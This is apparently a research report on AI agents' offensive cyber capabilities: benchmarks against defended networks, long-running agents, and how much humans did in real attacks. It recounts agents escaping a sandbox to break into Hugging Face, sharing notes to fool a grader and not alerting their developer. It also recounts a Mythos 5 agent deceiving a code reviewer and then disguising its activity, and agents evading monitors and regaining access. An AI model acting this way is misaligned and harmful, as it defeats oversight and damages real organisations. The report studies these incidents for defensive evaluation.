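| Simple scaffold | Lowers it | The agent's tools and memory; how much work went into improving them |
| Early version of a model | Usually lowers it | The exact version and the dates of the test |
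| Counting any success in several attempts | Raises it, compared with a single attempt | The number of attempts and successes; the cost of the failures |
| Refusals | Lower it | Which safeguards were off; how many runs ended in a refusal |
| Hints and feedback | Raise it | All the information the agent received, before and during the run |
| Cheating | Raises it, unless reviewers catch it | The rules; how reviewers checked the runs; how they scored runs with cheating |
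| Published solutions | Raise it | Whether the tasks are private; when any solutions appeared |
| Recognising a test | Unknown | Any signs of recognition in the records |
| No internet access | Probably lowers it on private tasks; removes a source of inflation on public ones | The access agents really had; any change since earlier tests |
| Errors in the set-up | Either way; the error on Zero Energy helped the models | Each error and the runs it affected |

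## Whether models adapt when a network is defended

Most published tests of AI attackers use networks where nobody responds to the attack. A few tests from 2026 include some opposition, but "defended" means quite different things in different tests, and an agent that copes with one kind of defense may fail against another.

### Kinds of defence and kinds of adaptation

Hardened settings are the simplest defence. Administrators install updates, set strong passwords and turn off services that nobody needs, so the attacker faces obstacles that stay the same throughout the attack. Automatic blocking reacts to the attacker by a fixed rule. For example, antivirus software deletes a suspicious file, or a firewall shuts out an address after too many failed logins. Monitoring that only records events has no effect on the attacker until somebody reads the record. An active defender reads it, works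 out what is happening and changes the network to stop this attacker, for example by cancelling a stolen password or disconnecting a machine. Zero Energy had hardened settings and automatic protection but, as Thesis9 notes, no security team was watching.

The attacker also needs several distinct abilities. It has to reach its goal without setting off alerts that a defender would act on. It has to recognise when a defender has noticed it, which takes interpretation, because a password that stops working may have expired or someone may have cancelled it. It also has to change course when blocked, which it can do without realising that it has been noticed. An agent whose connection fails may try the next machine, which is good enough against hardened settings. Against an active defender this may be a mistake, because whoever closed the first route is probably now watching the others.

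### Hardened settings and automatic blocking

*AgentCyberRange*, which researchers at Fudan University published in June 2026, combines several kinds of defence in one benchmark. Its first track has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. Of these, 56 were publicly known, 18 were previously undisclosed, and the designers planted the other 36. The second track has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. The agent starts with only the addresses of the entry points, and it has to break in there and spread as far as it can. Only 43 machines lie on the designers' attack paths, and the rest are decoys or ordinary supporting services.

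The researchers tested six systems, each a model paired with a scaffold, and gave each three attempts at every task. A system could take up to 150 steps on a web application or 500 on a network, with a time limit of two hours. At the lowest of three hint levels, it received only the target's address. The table gives the average success rate over the three attempts.

| Model and scaffold | Web, no hints | Web, most hints | Networks, no hints | Networks, most hints |
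|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 14.5% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, Claude Code | 8.2% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 8.2% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6, Kimi Code | 3.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 13.0% |

The network percentages are consistent with a total of 41 scored targets, which would mean GPT-5.5 took over about 13 per attempt without hints. The figures for Opus 4.7 leave out 12 runs in which it refused to continue.

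At the middle hint level on web applications, being told which pages were vulnerable doubled GPT-5.5's score to 32.1%. Also being told the type of flaw added less than one point, so its main difficulty was finding the flaws. On networks, the middle-level hint was a map, which raised its score only from 31.7% to 32.5%. Its score rose much more when the researchers named specific weaknesses. All six systems wasted many steps on machines that had no exploitable weakness, which would make them easier to catch on a monitored network.

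Four of the eight networks test skills that include getting past defences. Some have software that removes suspicious files or stops suspicious programs. In some, another AI agent acts as a defender and reacts to signs of an attack, such as repeated failed logins. There are also honeypots, fake services that legitimate users have no reason to touch, so contact with one strongly suggests an intruder.

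Automatic blocking often failed to stop the agents for long. When antivirus software deleted a malicious program, the agents could alter it and quickly regain a foothold. But they repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. In one range that the paper describes as defended, GPT-5.5 broke into machines in three separate parts of the network before getting stuck short of the final target.

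The paper is evidence that models can adapt to automatic blocking, but it doesn't show how much the defences, or the simulated defender, slowed them down. It has no counts of honeypot contacts or warnings, no figure for how often agents still made progress after setting one off, and no comparison of the same network with its defences on and off.

Newer, more capable models would probably score higher than the ones in the study, especially with more time, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted more than seven times the two-hour limit. Models have become better at recovering from ordinary failures. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts at CyScenarioBench, whose long scenarios require the agent to recover from failed steps. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27%. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

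### What monitoring picks up

Models have improved much less, if at all, at avoiding notice than at recovering from failure. Astra barely beat Sol on Irregular's evasion challenges. Astra never solved two of the 22 short challenges in Irregular's whole set, and both must have tested evasion because it always succeeded in the other categories. With so few challenges, the similar scores could hide a modest improvement. But the same two models differed greatly in recovering from failure, which suggests that one ability can improve without the other.

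The best evidence from a real system comes from AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of AISI's cloud research platform. The copy had no real data but had the same detection systems as the live platform. In one part, an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to read information that researchers should not see.

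Both this agent and a security researcher working with a model found a way to reach other users' work and data. The method took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. AISI has since fixed the flaw.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. AISI's more advanced monitoring identified some of the aggressive behaviour as anomalous, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials and some unexpected traffic. A company with only the basic system could therefore have missed the same intrusion.

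That doesn't mean the agent was good at hiding, because a basic system can miss a clumsy attacker too. AISI doesn't describe the agent reacting to the alerts or any defender stepping in during the runs, so the exercise tested the agent only against monitoring that recorded its activity.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) partly tested whether agents are noisy only because nobody has told them to be quiet. The attacking agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), was told to operate stealthily but still set off thousands of alerts. A newer model, or one trained with a penalty for each alert, might do better.

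### When a defender responds

That study was mainly designed to run the same attacker with and without a live AI defender. The defender could watch the logs, change passwords, block addresses and disconnect machines. It also had full documentation of the network and administrator access, as a real security team normally would.

On a network of six machines, the unopposed attacker captured all six flags in under half an hour. When a defender protected only one of the two web servers the attacker could enter through, the attacker switched to the other and captured four flags. It took 53 minutes to capture the first flag, compared with 29 minutes when unopposed. The attacker clearly adapted after being blocked, but the switch was easy because the second server had the same flaw as the first.

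When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured nothing within the one-hour limit, either on this network or on a larger one with 30 machines. But on the larger network, the defenders achieved this by blocking so much traffic that nobody could reach the servers, which would also halt a real company's business.

An earlier study, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), set AI attackers against AI defenders in contests where each side had systems to protect. The defenders fixed their flaws in 54.3% of cases, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3%. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when a fix counted only if the service stayed available, and to 15.2% when they also had to prevent every intrusion. Under these stricter rules, the difference between attackers and defenders was no longer statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with 46 cases on each side.

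Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two larger networks built for professional exercises, one representing a technology company and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender had a 30-minute head start in each defended run. The researchers tried Opus 4.6 as the defender, then alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

| Network | Defender | Length of run | Machines taken over |
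|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 found |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 found |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 found |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 found |
| Two organisations | None, first session | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Two organisations | None, all sessions | About 48 h | All |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
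| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

In the company network, the Opus defender changed every password in the central account system and blocked the attacker's address. But it didn't secure its own monitoring system, which let the attacker obtain a new administrator password. The attacker gained control of the central account system, as it had without a defender, but took about three times as long. This is the best published example of an agent overcoming a live defender.

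The defender's effect on how many machines the attacker took over is less certain. The attacker took over 6 machines in the defended session and 11 in its better undefended session, but it also took only 6 in the first undefended session, when several workstations crashed. With only one defended run for each defender, a difference of this size could be luck.

In the network of two organisations, the Opus defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and had shut it out by minute 48. The attacker kept adapting for the next six hours, trying different ways round the block and building two tools of its own, but it didn't take over anything.

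The smaller defender put its blocking rules on the wrong machine and never detected the attack, yet the attacker again took over nothing. The researchers attribute this mainly to strong passwords and other hardened settings that were already in place. Those settings may also partly explain the Opus defender's success. Seven hours with a defender are also too few to compare well with 48 hours without one.

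Several of the researchers work for a security company, Alias Robotics, and others for the firm that supplied the larger networks, so both employers have an interest in showing that AI defenders and realistic exercises are useful. The attacker sometimes paused and a person had to tell it to continue, though nobody gave it tactical advice. In early experiments, blocked attackers targeted the platform that hosted the test and the defender's own computer until the researchers prohibited this. This shows that the attackers would look for another route when blocked, but some of those routes existed only because the network was a test.

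Tests against people are rarer and harder to interpret. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes an American contest in April in which seven professionals attacked networks defended by students, with AI agents doing much of the work. While one of the professionals was at lunch and nobody was watching, an agent noticed that a defending team had installed new software, quickly broke into the machine and shared the password with other agents. But the professionals chose the agents' tasks and kept the agents "on a tight leash", and another agent installed malicious software on its own operator's computer.

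One team at the contest consisted entirely of AI agents, up to 32 of them, and finished seventh of 11, behind six student teams of eight people each. AI defenders of that period thus performed about as well as a middling team of trained students, so beating one does not necessarily show that an attacker could beat a good human team. *swarnam at wrccdc regionals* (qweary, 2026) describes a similar match in March between a human-run group of Claude agents and a defending team of 30 to 40 others.

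*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compares automated defenders with five people experienced in log analysis. All of them faced Lore, an automated attack tool, so the study measures how well the defenders did, not how a leading AI model adapts to them.

### Getting back in after eviction

A long campaign may depend on what happens after a defender finds and removes an intruder. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured how often a model regains access after a live defender evicts it from a foothold.

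The existing results come close in different ways. In the company network, the attacker got past changed passwords, but the defender never removed it from the machines it had taken over. In the network of two organisations, the attacker never had a foothold for the defender to remove. *AgentCyberRange* agents regained footholds after antivirus software deleted their programs, but the software removed only the file and did not search for the flaw that had let the agent in. The benchmark also restarts some machines during a run, which tests whether an agent keeps its access, but not whether it can do so while a defender searches for its way back in.

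A direct test would let an agent establish itself in a network, evict it at a time it could not predict, and then continue for hours or days. Evaluators could count the runs in which the agent regained access and check the records to see whether it had understood what happened. They would also need to vary how thoroughly the agent was evicted, because returning through access the defender forgot to remove is much easier than finding a new way in.

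RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI planned to simulate networks with real-time incident response. Zero Energy, which came later, did not include incident response of this kind.

### Whether speed can outrun the response

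AI agents have triggered honeypots, set off thousands of alerts even when told to be stealthy, and left obvious traces in real attacks. If they are this easy to detect, a competent security team should be able to stop them.

An alert helps only if somebody responds well, though. In the company network, alias2-mini noticed suspicious connections after about 20 minutes, whereas Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But alias2-mini changed no passwords, and it locked itself out of its own computer in the fourth hour. The attacker did as well against it as in its best undefended session. Opus 4.6 delayed the attacker far more because it took more useful action.

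A good response can still be fast enough. The Opus defender took 48 minutes in the other network, about 15% of the time GPT-6.2 Astra needed for its fastest run on Zero Energy. A defender that noticed the attack on Zero Energy and worked as quickly would have intervened while the attacker still had most of its work to do. But such a defender has to be on duty at all hours.

AI could cover defenders' night shifts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defenders to keep pace because both sides can use the same improving models. But mistakes can be more harmful for defenders. An attacker's agent can crash a server and move on, while a defender's agent that blocks every customer causes the damage it was meant to prevent. The lockouts in these experiments give some support to Dave Chismon's warning about this imbalance, reported by Martin.

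Scale is a further problem for defenders. The NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks. Suppose defenders stop 95% of intrusions in time. A group that can attack ten organisations a month without AI agents would succeed about once every two months. If agents let it attack 1,000 a month, about 50 attacks would succeed. Even if the agents were easier to detect and defenders stopped 99% of their attacks, about ten would still succeed each month.

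This calculation treats each organisation as isolated, but a noisy attack on one can warn others, which may then block the attacker's computers or fix the flaw. Warnings protect only the organisations that act on them quickly. Martin reports that the NCSC is concerned that AI leaves organisations that neglect the basics less margin for error. Being able to attack many organisations doesn't help an attacker who wants the files of a particular one.

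## How long agents keep going without human help

Stealing files from a particular organisation may take an attacker days or weeks, but most published tests end much sooner. The fullest records of AI agents working for longer come from two accidents in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI and AISI were testing went outside their tasks and acted against real organisations and people.

### One long run or many runs that share notes

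Agents that each run for a short time can sometimes complete a week-long job between them. Suppose a museum's catalogue of 5,000 records takes a week to correct. One agent might work through all the records, or fifty agents might each work for a few hours and leave notes for the next. The corrected catalogue would be the same, but only the first approach would show that an agent can keep track of a week's work.

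Sharing notes also makes a long job much less likely to fail. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance each day of crashing, running out of budget or losing track of its task. A single agent would last seven days less than 1% of the time. If ten agents share their notes, and a new agent replaces each failed one by the next morning, the work stops only if all ten fail on the same day. The group would last the week about 99% of the time. This assumes that the agents fail independently and that their notes are correct, neither of which was true of OpenAI's agents.

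A group may still have access to a network after every agent that helped it get in has stopped.

### The intrusion on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its network and driven the intrusion "end to end" (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI connected them to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

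OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, the benchmark of exploit-writing tasks, with tens of thousands of agents at once. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. On 8 July, days after OpenAI had closed one route out of the test environment, some of the agents found another route out and onto the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents obtained login details for Hugging Face on 10 July and were running their own code on its servers the next day. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. The Decoder reports that the attack lasted two and a half days, which matches the time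 the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems.

The agents reached a limited amount of data. Schneier's extract lists five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also obtained internal credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

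The agents spread through Hugging Face's network over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools and cut off the agents' access on Monday, 13 July. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion may therefore have lasted as long as it did partly because of the defenders' working hours.

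Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or helped the agents attack it. The agents' instructions were to solve each task by exploiting one assigned flaw. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents involved considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. OpenAI's staff had a chance to intervene when a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier ExploitGym run on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

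### How the agents lasted

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual runs. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. METR says Sol made mistakes and that some probably remain. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the text, though METR says no undisclosed removal was important to the conclusions.

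METR found that about 1,200 agents used a message board that agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, averaging only about 25 recorded actions each, not counting messages and planning. A few agents probably did far more than others, but no single agent carried out the whole intrusion.

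Even so, many individual runs lasted for days. The agent that found the login details on the morning of 10 July also found the first way into Hugging Face's internal systems, 19 hours later. Another agent assigned work from 9 July until at least 11 July, and hundreds of agents took part in the projects it organised. The earliest runs in METR's data began on the evening of 7 July, so an agent could have worked for just over four days by the time most of the group stopped early on 12 July. Hugging Face, which saw the attack from outside, described "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (a sandbox is an isolated computing environment). A victim can't easily tell whether a few long runs or hundreds of short ones produced such a swarm.

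The message board let agents hand work over. About ten hours after one agent set it up, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first passed on its notes, which showed the second that it could skip an inspection the first had already done. Technical resets sometimes wiped part of an agent's memory, but its messages survived. Agents that were nearly out of budget also ran risky experiments for the benefit of the others, which a lone agent could seldom justify.

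METR thinks the group of agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. It also says it can't tell how much coordinating helped the agents and how much it distracted them. They sometimes overwrote each other's work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

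At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that some outside process shut them down. Agents that run on the same company's computers can all stop for the same reason, so ten agents are more likely to fail together than the calculation above implies. Activity dropped sharply but didn't end. Other agents took over some of the coordination, and on 13 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services.

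The agents also spread a mistake through their shared notes. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks by cheating. They believed that an automated grader would read the records of their runs and reject such answers, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this work did not improve their scores. An attacker with a simpler goal would be less likely to make this particular error, but a false belief about a victim's network could spread through a group in the same way.

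### Losing access and keeping it

The end of the intrusion shows a little about how agents behave when a real defender evicts them. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One blamed maintenance or an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. Another told the group that the route no longer worked. METR describes no agent getting back in, but this is weak evidence that they couldn't, because the leading agents had already stopped and METR's investigation covers nothing after that day.

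Agents kept their access for longer inside OpenAI. From 26 June to 4 July, they had administrator-level control of an internal service that supplied software to the test environment. They lost it after their heavy use crashed the service, which led OpenAI to investigate and take it offline. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access. An alert that day led OpenAI to remove them.

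So agents can keep access for more than a week without human help, and one set of agents can inherit it from another. But OpenAI was not looking for intruders during most of that time, and the agents started inside its research systems. Keeping access would be much harder at a company that was searching for the intruder.

### How much carries over to a real attacker

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident therefore doesn't show that an attacker could have done the same with the models on sale in July. This limitation matters somewhat less now, because the Astra models that OpenAI later released took over Zero Energy, which Sol had failed to do.

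OpenAI has not published what the computing cost, but AISI's runs with GPT-6 Astra cost about $10 an hour. At that price, 700 agents working for two days would cost about $340,000. The true figure could be very different, since many agents joined only briefly and the model was different. A government could easily pay that much for an important target, but most criminals would want something cheaper.

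OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that the models had run with reduced refusals and without the filters that protect its public products. It later found in preliminary experiments that its production software and instructions cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. This is reassuring about accidents but less relevant to deliberate attacks, because an attacker would instruct the agents to break in. The filters matter more against deliberate attacks, and OpenAI says they would have flagged the test's tasks as unsafe.

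Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Both goals differ from a spy's or a criminal's, and neither gave the agents a reason to stay once they had searched Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to Axios, one agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", although it kept using its access. The agents may therefore have taken little data and not kept lasting access more because of their goal than because of limited ability.

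The agents succeeded at breaking in, but only as a means to a better result on the test. METR found that they never discovered a general way to fool the grader in the period it studied, and OpenAI's own summary agrees that they gained nothing. This makes METR's account more convincing than the statement in OpenAI's technical report that the group "successfully completed its objectives".

Schneier, discussing criminal liability, asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. A worm can also spread for days with nobody directing it, so duration and autonomy alone are not new. But a worm repeats the instructions its author wrote, while OpenAI's agents picked their own target, divided up the work and found new approaches when old ones failed.

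### AISI's incident

The second accident depended much more on a single agent. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents already had internet access, so they didn't need to break out. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

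Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent that was active between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but a human reviewer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless and considered how to carry on. The agent thus adapted to human opposition, though it was not operating on a defended network. Agents in other runs also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left for them, so again some of the work outlasted the run that began it.

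AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The serious attempts had failed, and its investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases. An error in some of the instructions had made the task appear impossible to solve within its limits. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents that had everything they needed behaved the same way.

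It is also unclear what the agent thought it was doing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent judged the website it was using "genuinely real", yet apparently decided the developers there were part of the test. In its first analysis, AISI found mixed evidence and could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack.

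### Accidents beside planned tests

Accidents like these have features that evaluators find hard to simulate. Hugging Face's network had real customers and staff, and its defenders wanted to remove the intruders. Nobody had deliberately created an attack route or checked that one existed.

A success rate can't be calculated from accidents. Outsiders usually hear about the runs that went furthest and seldom about the many that made no progress. Anthropic searched its test records after finding four cases in which a Claude model had mistakenly had access to the open internet. Claude reviewed 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged and found no other case as serious. Such events are evidently rare when nobody is trying to cause them. An attacker would be trying every time, so the accident rate is a poor guide to the attacker's chances.

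Agents have worked for days in planned tests. In OpenAI's July evaluation, many agents spent several days on what was supposed to be a single puzzle. GPT-6 Astra often worked on Zero Energy for nearly two days or longer.

| Case | Length | One agent or many | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | Median of 42.6 hours | One agent per run | The agent reached its goal |
| Intrusion on Hugging Face | About four and a half days of recorded actions | About 700 agents sharing notes | Most agents stopped on 12 July; Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July |
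| Control of an OpenAI service | 26 June to 4 July | Many agents sharing access | The service crashed and OpenAI took it offline |
| AISI's incident | 25 to 28 July | Mostly one agent; others reused what earlier runs had left | AISI stopped the runs |

It is harder to judge whether agents can keep going for weeks. METR's records cover less than one week, so they can't show whether an agent would still be making progress in its third week. Much of a long campaign also consists of waiting, while the victim's staff change passwords and replace machines. Working without pause for four days doesn't show that an agent can return after ten days of inactivity and notice what has changed.

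Evaluators could test this at moderate cost. At about $10 an hour, a two-week run would cost around $3,500 even if the agent never paused, and ten runs would cost about $35,000. To separate endurance from the benefit of shared notes, they could give one group of agents a common notebook and have the others work alone with the same total budget. Simulating a busy company for two weeks, with staff who respond to what they see, would probably be the harder part.

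## How much people did in the attacks seen so far

Criminals and spies have already used AI agents to attack the networks of real organizations. In the cases that AI companies and security firms have described in detail, agents did much of the hands-on work, but people usually chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. The cases differ most in whether anyone had to approve or correct the agents during an attack.

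### Five kinds of human work

A person can contribute to an attack by choosing the targets, building the system, approving key steps, fixing failures or using the results. A run can still be autonomous if people built the system and chose a target beforehand, but not if they approved a step or helped a stuck agent while it was running.

Using the results of an attack is harder to classify. A spy who wants copies of documents is done once the agent delivers them, but a criminal who wants a ransom still has to negotiate with the victim and collect the money. If a person does that work, the model has run only part of the campaign.

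### The GTG-1002 campaign

The GTG-1002 espionage campaign is still one of the most fully described cases. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

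The hackers built a framework that divided each attack into small technical jobs, gave them to copies of Claude and tracked progress. A person entered a target, and Claude then explored its systems with almost no guidance. People approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it and made the final decision on which data to take. Anthropic gives two accounts of how they controlled the use of stolen passwords. In one, people authorised using the passwords to spread through a network. In the other, people reviewed the passwords, but their approval was needed only for access to particularly sensitive systems, which would have left Claude to spread through the rest of the network alone.

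Claude worked alone for hours between approvals. In one of Anthropic's examples, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the review. Claude also kept track of its progress across sessions spanning several days.

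The reviews mattered because Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If an attack depends on five findings and each has an 80% chance of being genuine, all five will be genuine about 33% of the time. If a reviewer catches three-quarters of the false findings and has them corrected, that rises to about 77%, so a few minutes of human work could more than double the success rate. Reviews would help less if the agent checked its own findings, for example by trying a password before reporting it.

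Anthropic also found evidence that the hackers handed lasting access to other teams after the first intrusions had produced the intelligence they wanted. If so, people may well have done the slowest part of the espionage, staying in a network for months. The campaign therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could do that part alone.

### What "80 to 90%" counts

The best-known figure about the campaign is Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but it isn't clear what counts as the work. Anthropic applies the estimate to "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on steps of an attack, but puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", which should also include strategy and preparation. The two shares can be expected to add up to 100% only if tactical work and total effort are the same thing.

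The figures don't match any obvious way of counting either. At its busiest, Claude carried out several operations a second. Even two a second would be 7,200 an hour, so if Anthropic had counted actions, the human share at those times would have been far below 1%. Measured in hours, the human share in the two examples would be about 3 to 5% if short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long ones, but could be anywhere from 1% to 14% if they didn't. If Anthropic had included the time people spent building the framework, the human share might have been well above 20%. Anthropic says it based the estimate on the pace of operations, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it published no calculation.

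Some retellings simplified the figure further. The title of Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) uses the top of Anthropic's range and presents the model's share of the work as the attack's degree of autonomy. An attack in which a model does 90% of the work isn't 90% autonomous if it would have stopped without the 10% done by people.

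Anthropic did not publish how often the operators rejected or corrected Claude's recommendations, which would be a more useful number. If they approved every recommendation, the attacks could probably have run without their approval, but if they rejected a third, the campaign depended on them.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had given outsiders nothing to check. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that help defenders recognise an attack on their own networks. He added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist known as djnn, who asked what tools the hackers had used, what they had taken and who was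 at risk. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it traced the attack to the Chinese state, and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the link at the time.

Anthropic told CyberScoop that it had shared indicators with technology firms. Those firms could use them to protect themselves and their customers, but the public still could not check Anthropic's account.

Indicators such as an internet address or a file left on a victim's machine can confirm that an attack took place, but not whether a person or a model chose the next step, so publishing them would not have settled the argument about autonomy. The best evidence for that is the record of what the hackers asked Claude to do and when they intervened, which Anthropic has but outsiders don't.

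Beaumont's point about familiar techniques doesn't contradict Anthropic either, because the company wrote that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools. It considered the attack new because people had to do so little to combine those tools.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack. Meta published open models, so it also had a commercial interest in the dispute.

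The low success rate is a better reason for caution. SC Media puts it at roughly 10 to 17%, taking "a handful" to mean three to five of the 30 targets. It suggests that either the defences worked well or the AI-driven approach had serious limits. We can't tell which from the rate alone, because nobody knows how many of the same organisations a skilled human team would have broken into. An attacker may accept a low success rate if each extra target takes only a few minutes of human time.

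### Google's case with no human in the loop

Google's threat reports for 2026 describe attackers supervising their agents less and less. In a case from the second quarter of the year, an attacker set up agents to look for weaknesses and collect passwords in bulk. CyberInsider reports that the agents fixed errors as they arose, without continuous human input. The campaign took less than six hours. Accounts differ on whether the attacker or the agents carried out the initial break-in. According to CyberInsider, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then created the automated system, while ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* credits the agents with the break-in too.

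In November Google went further, saying that exploit_agent, the system that turned new software fixes into attacks, ran without human involvement at any stage. Otto reports that investigators examined the operation's code and a server where the hackers kept victims' data. The code contained comments in Russian, and a settings file included instructions on where to enter the keys that give access to language models. So at least one person was expected to configure the system and give it access to models.

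The code is good evidence that nobody had to approve each attack. It is much weaker evidence of what happened when the system failed, because it shows only what the system was built to do. Investigators would need records of the system's runs to learn how often it got stuck and whether somebody then repaired it.

It is also uncertain who chose the targets. The data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. A system that attacked every site running a vulnerable program would probably have hit many countries and kinds of organisation. The narrower pattern suggests that someone gave the system a list or a search area, although the server may have held data from only part of the operation.

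A system can run automatically without adapting after it is detected. If it attacks many websites, it can respond to a blocked attack by trying the next site. It never has to recognise that a defender has noticed it, find another way into the same network or regain lost access. Worms could already spread without human direction, but in exploit_agent the models also worked out the flaw and wrote the attack, which used to require a skilled person. This reduces human involvement, but only at the beginning of an intrusion.

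The attacks may not have been a hard test of the system. Investigators found a script that removed other attackers' access to the same sites, which suggests the hackers expected other intruders to be there already.

### Eight months of attacks with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the widest range of human involvement, in operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. At one end, people asked Claude for help building malicious software. In other cases, Claude acted on victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. At the other end, groups of agents explored, broke into and stole from several victims at once, for hours or days at a time, with minimal human input.

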